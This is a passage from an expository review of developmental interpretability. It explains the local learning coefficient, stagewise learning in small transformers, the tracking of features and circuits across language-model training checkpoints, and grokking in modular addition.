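The LLC does not measure how steep the valley is. If the loss is 100w², the low-loss stretch is ten times shorter than for w² at every tolerance, but it shrinks at the same rate as the tolerance falls, so the LLC is still ½. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC, while d weights that each behave like w² give an LLC of d/2. At (1, 1), the two-weight network has an LLC of ½, as if it had only one weight, because moving along the curve of solutions does not change the loss.

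### Why the theory predicts stages

The connection with stages comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not follow one set of weights through training. It assigns a probability to every possible set and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The resulting distribution is the posterior. A region of weights has a probability roughly proportional to e^−F, where

F ≈ nL + λ log n

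Here n is the number of examples, L is the loss of the best weights in the region and λ is their LLC. The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises complexity. The first grows faster with n, so once n is large enough, a more complex solution that fits better has the lower total.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 2, and another has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 10. After 1,000 examples, the simpler region is about 190 times as probable as the complex one, but after 1,250, the complex region is about 230 times as probable as the simpler one. In singular learning theory, a phase transition is this kind of switch, which is a stricter meaning than a sudden change in behaviour. The formula predicts a series of such switches, each to a solution with lower loss and higher LLC.

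### Estimating it with a noisy walk

Nobody can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by starting at a checkpoint and taking many small random steps. Each step combines a downhill push calculated from a batch of data, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

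where β controls how strong the downhill push is compared with the noise. The standard choice is 1/log n. If we leave out the pull, the formula gives exactly ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴, because the same amount of noise raises the average loss only half as much for w⁴.

Lau's group tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the exact LLCs are known, and the estimates were accurate. No exact values are available for ordinary networks, so for the image classifier ResNet18 the group could only compare similar runs. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLCs and more accurate networks.

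A strong pull biases the estimate, making a solution look simpler than it is. For w², a pull as strong as the downhill push halves the estimate to ¼, which is the correct value for w⁴. If the pull is too weak, the walk can escape to better weights, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative. The LLC itself also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, and *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the neighbourhood can never raise it.

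These problems are worse in the middle of training, because an intermediate checkpoint is usually not at a minimum and so, strictly speaking, has no LLC. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) got stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull, but they warn that settings that work well at the end of training can fail earlier. They also replaced n with the much smaller batch size when choosing the noise level, and reused the same random noise at every checkpoint to make the curve smoother. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises this kind of estimate for needing many passes through the data and an ad hoc pull, and proposes measuring local volume from a few samples instead. For now, the rise and fall of an LLC curve is more informative than its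 exact values.

### Stages in very small networks

In 2023, Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues tested the theory on the toy model of superposition, a small network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and is trained to reconstruct it. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. When the compressed version has two dimensions, each feature is represented by an arrow in a plane, and in some of the network's solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon.

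Both Bayesian sampling and SGD switched fairly quickly between arrangements, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at each switch. Lau and colleagues describe the loss falling in steps while the LLC rose in steps. This is the best evidence that the Bayesian theory can describe real training, but it comes from a network simple enough for researchers to work out many of its solutions mathematically.

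Hoogland's group then applied the method to a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and divided training wherever the curve was nearly flat, which gave five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure during each stage. The first version of the paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports how much the loss and the LLC changed.

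| Training steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow another |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common runs of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads began to strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No major change found |

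The researchers checked each interpretation with a separate measurement. At the end of the first stage, for example, the model's predictions were closest to those based on pairs of tokens. During the second stage, removing information about token positions began to raise the loss, which fits with the model learning longer sequences. In this stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit also began to read from and write to shared directions, before their attention patterns visibly changed. So the plateaus in the LLC do not mark when the circuit began to develop.

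They also trained transformers with about 50,000 parameters on a regression task. Each input contained several example pairs (x, y) generated by a hidden linear rule, where x was a list of numbers and y a single number, and the network had to predict y for a new x. These networks also went through five stages. They first learned to predict zero, which is the best answer that ignores the examples, and then learned to use the examples. In the third and fourth stages, the LLC fell and the loss on typical inputs kept improving, but predictions for unusually large inputs got worse. Many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales activations, also went to zero. The researchers found no major change in the last stage.

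In the first version of the paper, the regression results came from five random seeds and the language results from one. The later version reports similar stages in further runs on both tasks.

These results are good evidence that the LLC responds to real changes in a network, but weaker evidence that its plateaus are the right places to divide training. The researchers chose the boundaries first and then looked for something that changed between them, and a network that is learning quickly is nearly always changing in some way. Some of the measured changes also continued across the boundaries. The previous-token heads, for example, were still growing in the fourth stage. Hoogland and colleagues say that the changes match the stages only roughly and that nobody has established a causal connection.

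The falling LLC is also a problem for the theory, because the Bayesian switches in the example above and the sequence of saddle points in linear networks both lead to more complex solutions. A drop in the LLC at constant loss would fit the formula for F, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet fully explains these stages. The LLC decrease in the language model was small, so its cause is especially hard to establish.

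### Looking inside a stage

An LLC for the whole network shows that something changed but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, by George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), measures the LLC of one attention head at a time by varying that head's weights and keeping the others fixed. In the same kind of two-layer language model, the curves for individual heads gradually separated as the heads took on different roles.

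They also measured the LLC on particular kinds of text, which helped show what each head had specialised in. The study identified a previously unknown circuit for multigrams, which are recurring groups of tokens that need not be next to each other. Identifying a circuit is more useful for explaining a network than listing overall stages, because researchers then have a specific component they can ablate.

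Minniti and colleagues tried to build a simplified model of a network from its training record. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers to turn digits into English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They estimated how much each layer's weight changes in each interval of training helped each prediction. They looked for groups of predictions that training improved at the same time, which gave 13 candidate units. Three formed almost entirely in the first interval between checkpoints, and the others formed in separate periods between about 250 and 1,500 steps.

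They used these units to train a simpler network to reproduce the original one at 200 checkpoints. It had 36% as many parameters and chose the same word as the original about 85% of the time. For 23 of its 39 smallest working parts, a simple description predicted fairly well when the part would be active in new examples. This is a small-scale, imperfect version of what the strong form of the accretion hypothesis describes.

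The method also assumes that a prediction either uses a unit or doesn't, which makes discrete pieces easier to find. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the method on ordinary language, and they say researchers still need to check whether the same units appear in different runs and whether interventions on the simpler network match the mechanisms of the original.

### What else researchers have found in 2026

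The timing of stages depends heavily on the data. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained transformers on artificial languages with random grammars. In one type of grammar, the networks first learned to predict a symbol from the previous one, and later from the previous three. Doubling the vocabulary doubled the time scale of the first stage but multiplied that of the second by about eight. Changing the grammar brought these time scales closer together, and in another type of grammar the networks learned everything in a single stage.

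In larger models, the divisions are still fairly coarse. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) examines checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo3, another language model with published checkpoints, and divides training into an early noisy period, a period of rapid learning, and a plateau in which the models' representations of words stabilize. The models mastered word forms and grammar before those representations stabilized. This order is informative, but almost any quantity that changes quickly and then settles would give a similar three-part division.

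*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the Bayesian formula to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn rewards. A strategy's regret is how far its reward falls short of the best possible reward. The formula predicts that training will move in stages from simple strategies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

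### Is the suddenness only in the measurement?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparently sudden abilities result from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets credit only if all five are right. If it gets each token right independently with probability 0.5, it answers about 3% of questions correctly. At 0.8 the score is 33%, and at 0.95 it is 77%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

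They were mainly comparing models of different sizes, but the same problem can arise when researchers compare checkpoints, which is a good reason to distrust a jump in an all-or-nothing score. The scoring problem doesn't explain the sudden changes in small transformers described above, because those also appear in the loss, which reflects small improvements. For induction heads, researchers have also changed when the drop in loss occurs by supplying parts of the circuit, which they could not do if the drop came only from the scoring rule.

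A sudden change in behaviour can follow gradual internal changes. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes transformers that slowly learned useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, and then quite suddenly mastered the whole task. The networks saw each training example only once, so the improvement was not a switch from memorising examples to learning a general rule. A researcher who looked only at checkpoints from around the jump in performance would miss much of how the solution developed.

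The choice of metric can also hide sudden changes. Averaging over many examples smooths them out, as in Michaud's artificial task. The most convincing cases are therefore those where several measurements change together, including one the researchers chose in advance.

### Does a Bayesian theory describe SGD?

In her review of the developmental interpretability agenda, Vanessa Kosoy identified the relationship between ideal Bayesian inference and SGD as a key gap. Bayesian inference considers every possible set of weights, which would take far too much computation for a real network, while SGD follows a single path. With enough data, the posterior can jump from one region of weights to another, even if the weights in between have a high loss. SGD has to move in small steps and may never find the better region.

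The two processes also have different causes. In the Bayesian formula, n counts examples, and a transition happens because more data change the balance between fit and complexity. During training, a network can change suddenly while going through the same data again, because some weights have grown large enough to matter. The equations for linear networks predict such sudden learning without any Bayesian reasoning.

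The main reply to Kosoy's concern comes from the toy model of superposition, where SGD and Bayesian sampling moved between similar solutions. Hoogland and colleagues are cautious about larger networks. They describe the Bayesian process as an analogy that guided their method, and say its general connection with deep learning is not yet understood.

The LLC can still be useful if the analogy fails. It describes the shape of the loss around a checkpoint regardless of how training got there, so researchers can still treat a change in it as a sign that something happened during training. But they would no longer have the theoretical reason to expect that flat parts of the curve separate meaningful stages.

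### Changes that are too small or too numerous

Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce separate stages in the LLC of a whole network. Even in their 3-million-parameter model, the LLC changed by only 1.57 during the stage when previous-token heads began to strengthen, compared with 26.4 in the first stage. A larger network has many more components, so the effect of one small circuit forming could easily be too small to distinguish from other changes in the LLC.

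The quantisation model suggests that this gets worse as training continues. With α = 0.4, doubling the length of training increases the number of learned quanta by about 64%, so a network that has learned 1,000 quanta would learn about 640 more, each with a smaller effect on the average loss than the ones before. Their periods of rapid learning would overlap, leaving no quiet intervals between stages.

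Daniel Murfet, who had the idea of dividing training at LLC plateaus, and his co-authors on the Hoogland paper suggest narrowing the measurement. Wang's group showed that measuring the LLC of a single head, or on a particular kind of text, can reveal changes that the overall curve hides. This partly solves the problem, but there are too many combinations of components and data to test them all, so researchers lose some of the method's main advantage, which was that they didn't need to know what they were looking for.

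Stages in which a model learns rare behaviour are the hardest to find, and they may matter most for safety. If a model learns to behave differently on one text in a million, the average loss changes by only a millionth of the change on that text. Neither the overall loss curve nor the LLC of the whole network is likely to show it. Measuring the loss or LLC on texts of that kind might reveal it, but someone would have to suspect the behaviour first.

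## Following features and circuits across checkpoints

The loss and the LLC can show that a network changed between two checkpoints. To explain the network by its changes, researchers also have to identify which features and circuits changed, which requires finding the same feature in both checkpoints. A feature usually corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, but this direction can drift during training.

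Suppose a layer's activations consist of just two numbers. At one checkpoint, French text raises the first number, and later layers use it to recognise French. At the next checkpoint, French text raises the second number, and later layers use that one instead. The two directions are perpendicular, so someone comparing directions would conclude that the old feature had vanished and a new one had formed, although the network treats French text exactly as before. If German text now raises the first number, they could also make the reverse mistake of concluding that the old feature had persisted, although its direction now represents something else.

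Drift is easier to follow between checkpoints that are close together. If a direction turns by 10 degrees from one checkpoint to the next, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. After nine such turns, the last direction can be perpendicular to the first.

### Three ways to match features

Most of this work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activations x into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

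f = TopK(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Because an SAE starts from random weights, feature 17 in one SAE does not correspond to feature 17 in another, even if both were trained on the same checkpoint.

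Stecher and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of seven checkpoints, at four layers of Pythia-160M and four of Pythia-410M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as input activations, and 32 features could be active at once. To match features between neighbouring checkpoints, they chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation in activity and kept the pairs that passed their threshold of 0.5. They treated an unbroken chain of pairs as a single feature followed across checkpoints.

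Maximising the total correlation can separate a feature from its closest match. For example, if feature A has a correlation of 0.8 with X and 0.7 with Y, while B has a correlation of 0.75 with X and 0.1 with Y, the procedure pairs A with Y and B with X, because that gives a total of 1.45 rather than 0.9. Errors can also build up along a chain of matches. If two successive links each have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the first feature and the last can be as low as −0.5. Stecher's group also compared their most stable features directly with the final versions, which can reveal such errors.

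*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, a method that starts each checkpoint's SAE with the weights of the previous one and then adapts it to the new checkpoint. Feature 17 in one SAE is treated as the successor of feature 17 in the previous one, so no matching step is necessary. The paper uses the resulting series to study how features form, how their meanings change and how their directions drift. However, the method assumes this continuity without testing it. If the network drops a feature, training may gradually change the corresponding SAE column to describe something else under the same number.

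A crosscoder learns one set of features for all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, gave the same text to 32 checkpoints and trained a crosscoder on all their activations:

f = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b) and âₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

Here aₜ is the list of activations at checkpoint t, and σ is a function that sets most feature strengths to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder Eₜ and decoder Dₜ, but all checkpoints share the list of strengths f. A feature can therefore point in a different direction at every checkpoint and still count as the same feature.

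The crosscoder's loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with a feature's activation multiplied by the length of its direction, summed over the checkpoints. If a feature does not exist yet at a checkpoint, a long direction there would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks the direction's length to almost zero. Ge and his co-authors use this length to measure how strongly the feature is present, and they checked the measure against linear classifiers trained on the activations.

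| Method | Why two features count as the same | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | They are active on the same text | A chain breaks because the second SAE divided up the activations differently |
| SAEs passed on | The later one began as a copy of the earlier one | A feature keeps its number but comes to describe something else |
| Crosscoder | They share one list of strengths | A feature that changes what it responds to looks like two features |

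The first and third methods both identify a feature by what activates it and let its direction change freely. Neither works very well for a feature that gradually broadens, such as one that responds to French at step 5,000 and to both French and Spanish by step 100,000. The crosscoder needs more than one feature to describe it, because each feature gets only one strength for each piece of text.

### What SAEs find when nothing has changed

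Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the usual automatic scores for how interpretable SAE features are do not separate trained transformers from random ones. Stecher's SAEs found 3,327 active features in the untrained Pythia-160M, compared with 2,408 in the finished model.

Even with random weights, a network gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on a particular token. Ge and colleagues found such features at step 0. A feature with a sensible label at step 10,000 is therefore not necessarily a product of training. Researchers can check the untrained network and also test whether removing the feature changes the model's predictions.

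The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the SAE's starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared with both seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and several types of SAE, and it was worse for the TopK type, which Stecher's group used, than for an older type. They concluded that people should treat an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations, but not as a complete list of the features the model really uses. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists this instability among the known failure modes of SAEs.

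This could have a large effect on a study that trains a new SAE for each checkpoint. In Stecher's study, a feature had to be matched five times to survive from step 1,000 to the end of training. If 30% of features were matched each time, independently of earlier matches, only 0.2% would survive all five, even in a network that had stopped changing. In Pythia-160M, 0.6% of the least widely active quarter of features survived. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the models and matching rules differ, and because a feature that SAEs find reliably once will probably turn up again. But such a low survival rate is poor evidence that the network itself lost those features.

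Among the most widely active quarter of features, 43% survive, which is harder to explain away because each match would have to succeed about 84% of the time. Even so, some features may survive in the record because SAEs find them easily. Training two SAEs on the same checkpoint and matching their features would provide a good baseline. Only losses beyond that baseline would count as changes in the network.

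Stecher's group repeated their analysis with other random seeds, and the number of stable features varied by at most 12%. This suggests that the number doesn't depend much on the seed, but two seeds could each give about 50 stable features without giving the same ones.

The spacing of checkpoints can also distort the results. Stecher's first comparison covers 1,000 steps, and the other five together cover 142,000. If every comparison produced the same number of apparent new features, the rate per step would be about 28 times higher in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards, not far below the fortyfold difference Stecher reports. But spacing does not fully explain the early turnover. When Stecher counted each new feature once for every position in the text where it was active, the count for Pythia-160M fell from about 1.29 million in the first comparison to 154,000 in the second.

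### When features form

Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Their 32 checkpoints included 20 from before step 10,000, which gives a much closer view of early training than Stecher's seven. They found two main groups of features. Features in the first group existed in the untrained network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Those in the second group were absent at first and mostly began to form around step 1,000, some growing abruptly and others gradually.

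Most features in the second group were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that first appears at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from that step onwards. By this measure, features persist much better than in Stecher's study. The crosscoder avoids the problem of mismatched SAEs, but it may overstate persistence. It has room for only a limited number of features, so it can save space by merging similar features from different checkpoints into one long-lived feature.

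Around step 1,000, the directions of most features changed so much that the old and new ones were nearly perpendicular. Afterwards they turned more slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from just after the change. The measured features were only beginning to form around step 1,000. Before that, their vectors had almost no length, so their directions may have been mostly noise. Matching features by direction across this step may therefore be misleading, because it would suggest that almost all of them had been replaced.

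Later features were often more complex, in line with the simplicity bias found in other networks. Ge's group had Claude Sonnet 4 rate 100 features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), based on the text that activated them most. The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the time when each feature was strongest, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of their variation. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for continuing repeated patterns, and others that depend on the wider context, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

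The loss fell steeply before most of these features began to form. During that period, the models' predictions came close to matching the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens in ordinary text. Ge and colleagues suggest that the network first learns these coarse statistics without forming distinct features. If so, feature tracking misses the part of training in which the loss falls fastest, and researchers need other tools to explain it.

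Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on only two or three checkpoints at a time. They estimated how much each feature affected the model's output at each checkpoint, rather than measuring the length of the feature's direction, and expressed the results as shares that add up to one. The length shows how strongly the crosscoder uses a feature to rebuild the activations, but the model may do little with that feature.

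One crosscoder compared a model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature that detected the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its effect at the first checkpoint, 33% at the second and 15% at the last. A feature for "-ists", as in "elitists", declined similarly. In general, simple or uninterpretable features faded, while features that detected grammatical patterns appeared and grew stronger by 286 billion tokens.

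The crosscoders worked reasonably well across these gaps. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2. For checkpoints further apart in training, the loss rose by about 0.35, and more of the crosscoder's features were never active. Comparisons between early and late checkpoints, which are often the ones researchers most want to make, are therefore less complete than comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints.

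Fading features are a problem for the strong form of the accretion hypothesis. An explanation of the network at 1 billion tokens would prominently include the "-ans" feature, and much of that explanation would no longer matter by the end of training. Ge's results are more encouraging, since most features that formed after the early turning point lasted. Both findings fit a compromise in which researchers start the explanation after the first few thousand steps instead of at step 0.

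### About fifty features that last

Stecher and colleagues looked for features that last, and called a feature a persistent carrier if its chain covered at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training (steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). Only 51 features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M met this condition. Of these, 73% in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M were already present at step 1,000, when less than 1% of training was complete.

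The definition favours early features. A chain of four checkpoints has to start at one of the first three, so a feature that formed after step 40,000 could not qualify. Stecher's group also tried a stricter rule that required a feature to appear at all six checkpoints. That left 37 features in the smaller model. All of them were present at step 1,000, but they had to be, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

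They then tested whether the models depend on the carriers by ablating them across all four layers at once, and repeated the test on two comparison groups. Features in the first group, like the carriers, had many narrower features nested inside them, meaning that the narrower ones were active on part of the same text. Features in the second group were active about as often as the carriers but had none nested inside them. In a separate test, they kept the carriers but reset their weights to their values at step 1,000. The table shows how much each change raised the loss, with 95% confidence intervals where reported.

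| Change to the finished model | Pythia-160M (nats) | Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Remove features with others nested inside them but shorter histories | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Remove equally active features with none nested inside them | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |
| Restore the carriers' early output directions | 0.96 | 0.61 |
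| Restore the carriers' early encoder weights | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The first two rows matter most for the accretion hypothesis because the two groups differ mainly in their histories. In Pythia-410M, removing the carriers clearly did more damage than removing the other group. In Pythia-160M, the intervals overlap between 0.51 and 0.90, so this experiment does not establish that a long history makes a difference there. The intervals reflect only variation across 32 pieces of text, and would be wider if they included variation between SAEs.

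An appendix divides the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 32 with clearer labels, such as features for words that open a sentence, raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats, though the interval is very wide (0.06 to 2.55). Many of the 19 respond to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, to the symbol that replaces unreadable characters, or to pieces of web-page code. So almost all the measured importance of this model's early features comes from ones that have little to do with what a reader would call meaning. These features may be essential for processing text, but an explanation built around them would leave out most of what makes a language model interesting.

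Restoring the carriers' early output directions was slightly worse than deleting the carriers. The figure for restoration lies above the interval for deletion in Pythia-410M, but well inside it in Pythia-160M. Later layers may misread a contribution sent in an early direction, whereas deleting the feature removes the contribution. Since the carriers responded to much the same text from step 1,000 on, Stecher and colleagues conclude that training fixes early what a carrier responds to and works out much of its effect later.

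The swap alone does not show that the model came to depend more on the carriers. In the French example, the direction changed completely, but its effect on predictions stayed the same because the later layers changed with it. Putting the old direction into the new network would still cause errors. Removing the carriers at each checkpoint gives better evidence. In Pythia-160M, the damage from removing them grew during training, apart from a dip at step 120,000, so the model did come to depend on them more.

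Stecher's group could partly predict which features would last. A simple statistical model using six measurements from step 1,000, such as how widely a feature was active, scored a future carrier higher than another feature about 80% of the time. But the scores were a weak basis for picking out individual features. Only four of the 37 highest-scoring features in Pythia-160M became carriers, which is still nine times as many as chance would give.

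They also describe the carriers as seeds around which the rest of the network organises. The share of active features in Pythia-160M that were linked to a carrier rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% by the end of training. A link means that a narrower feature tends to be active where a broader one is. The broad feature may have helped the narrow one to form, or the two may respond to related text. To tell these apart, researchers would have to suppress some carriers early in training and see whether the linked features still appeared, as others did with syntactic attention in BERT.

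In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active SAE features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. Training the SAE on ten times as much data made almost no difference. Stecher and colleagues traced the collapse to a change in the layer's activations, which had become concentrated in about 13 dimensions, too few for this kind of SAE to divide into sparse features. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. The layer had changed a great deal, but the drop in the count mainly reflects the SAE's failure to describe it rather than a loss of features.

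### Circuits that change their parts

One way to avoid the matching problem is to follow a computation instead of its components. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues did this for several Pythia models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task, and they repeated the search at each checkpoint.

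The most detailed example is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John". A last group copies "Mary" to the output or lowers the probability of "John".

The heads that did these jobs changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens (about step 1,900) and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion (about step 14,000). On another task, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday, lost that role late in training just as a head in a later layer took over. Performance stayed about the same.

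To see whether the method itself had changed during training, Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit that fully trained models use to identify indirect objects, then measured how much earlier checkpoints relied on each of its three steps. They disabled the heads for one step, let the damage reach the output only through the next step, and compared it with the damage from disabling everything that could feed into that next step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores stayed fairly steady and were generally above 50%, and those for the last step were above 70%.

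This supports the hypothesis at the level of algorithms. An explanation of how the model finds the indirect object at step 20,000 would still be broadly right at step 143,000, although a list of the heads involved would be out of date. But the test covers one simple task, and it starts only once every type of head in the final circuit is present, so it can't show whether the model used a different method before that. The scores measure how much each group of heads matters, so they could also stay the same while the details of what the heads compute changed.

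Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits in larger models generally kept more of their components from one checkpoint to the next. The circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" was an exception and changed substantially even late in training.

In 2025, Ge and colleagues saw a similar turnover among features. They studied sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". At different points in training, three different features contributed most to the correct answer. At each checkpoint, removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen recovered it.

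What sounds like the same structure can appear to form at quite different times depending on whether a study follows features or heads. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads in most Pythia models formed soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. Most of Ge's induction features in Pythia-6.9B appeared after step 10,000. The gap may partly be due to the studies using different models and Ge's group looking at only one layer. A simpler possible explanation is that a single induction head can copy any token, while a crosscoder may need many features to describe what the head copies, and the rarer features could take much longer to form.

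According to Biderman and colleagues, most circuit studies in 2026 still examine one model, and often one checkpoint. The evidence that algorithms persist when the components implementing them change therefore comes from a few simple tasks, nearly all in Pythia models.

### What the predictions depend on

Some abilities that a network learns early remain in the finished network, where researchers can isolate them. Language models learn to predict from pairs of tokens, or bigrams, early in training. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), Chang and Bergen searched fully trained models for the weights responsible for these predictions. Their method learns a number between 0 and 1 for each weight and gradually pushes it toward 0 or 1 to determine which weights to keep. The weights they found were both sufficient and necessary for bigram predictions, and were important to the model's overall performance.

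This makes it unlikely that the model discards what it learned first. But the search covered finished models, so it does not show that the same weights made the bigram predictions early on. As with the names and the indirect objects, the function could have survived while the parts changed. Running the search on early checkpoints and comparing the weights would help show whether they did. It would also avoid the problem of matching features, since each weight keeps its place in the network throughout training.

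*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that most of what feature methods describe has little influence on predictions. The researchers examined eight checkpoints and six layers in each of seven language models. They split the activations into components with standard methods such as singular value decomposition, and learned how much of each component to keep. They then put the reduced activations back into the model and measured its predictions on new text.

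The typical selection kept 73.0% of the components when the aim was to rebuild the activations, but 6.6% when the aim was to preserve the model's predictions. The smaller selection lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. It rebuilt the activations barely better than the average activation would, with an error of 0.96 compared with 1 for the average. SAEs and crosscoders are trained to rebuild activations, so many of the features they track may vary a lot without affecting the model's predictions.

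Bernas and colleagues also tried to rebuild the final activations from components found at earlier checkpoints. This typically reduced accuracy by 2.7 points, which suggests that much of the useful information is already present in some form by then. But they first had to learn a conversion from the old components to the new ones, and they warn that success may reflect the conversion's flexibility as much as any real continuity.

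Despite its title, the study does not show when any concept becomes sufficient. It measured groups of components, did not follow individual concepts across checkpoints, and used only one setting for the trade-off between size and accuracy. In the three Pythia models, the reduced activations disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints, but in EuroBERT-210M, a model that fills in hidden words, they disturbed predictions less.

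## When later training removes or reuses earlier structure

Training can remove structure as well as add it. For example, a language model can lose its feature for "-ans", and a head that copies names can suddenly stop doing so. Researchers have explained how such losses happen, but mainly for small networks. Some of these networks discard a whole solution or switch to another one. Others keep a component but change what it does, or keep it after it has stopped mattering.

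### Grokking: a memorised solution disappears

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others until around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

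The final network adds numbers by turning them into angles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. It then combines the two inputs with a standard identity from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Angles wrap around, so the network needs no separate step for sums above 112. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is exactly 1 for the right answer. With one frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. The network used five frequencies, and if all five count equally, the highest average score for a wrong answer is 0.52, because an answer that is nearly right at one frequency is far off at another.

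Nanda and his co-authors checked this account by ablating frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing all the others lowered it by 70%. They then turned these ablations into two progress measures, which track a hidden change during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, and it measures how well the final algorithm already works. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those five are removed, and it measures how much the network can still do by memorising.

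| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

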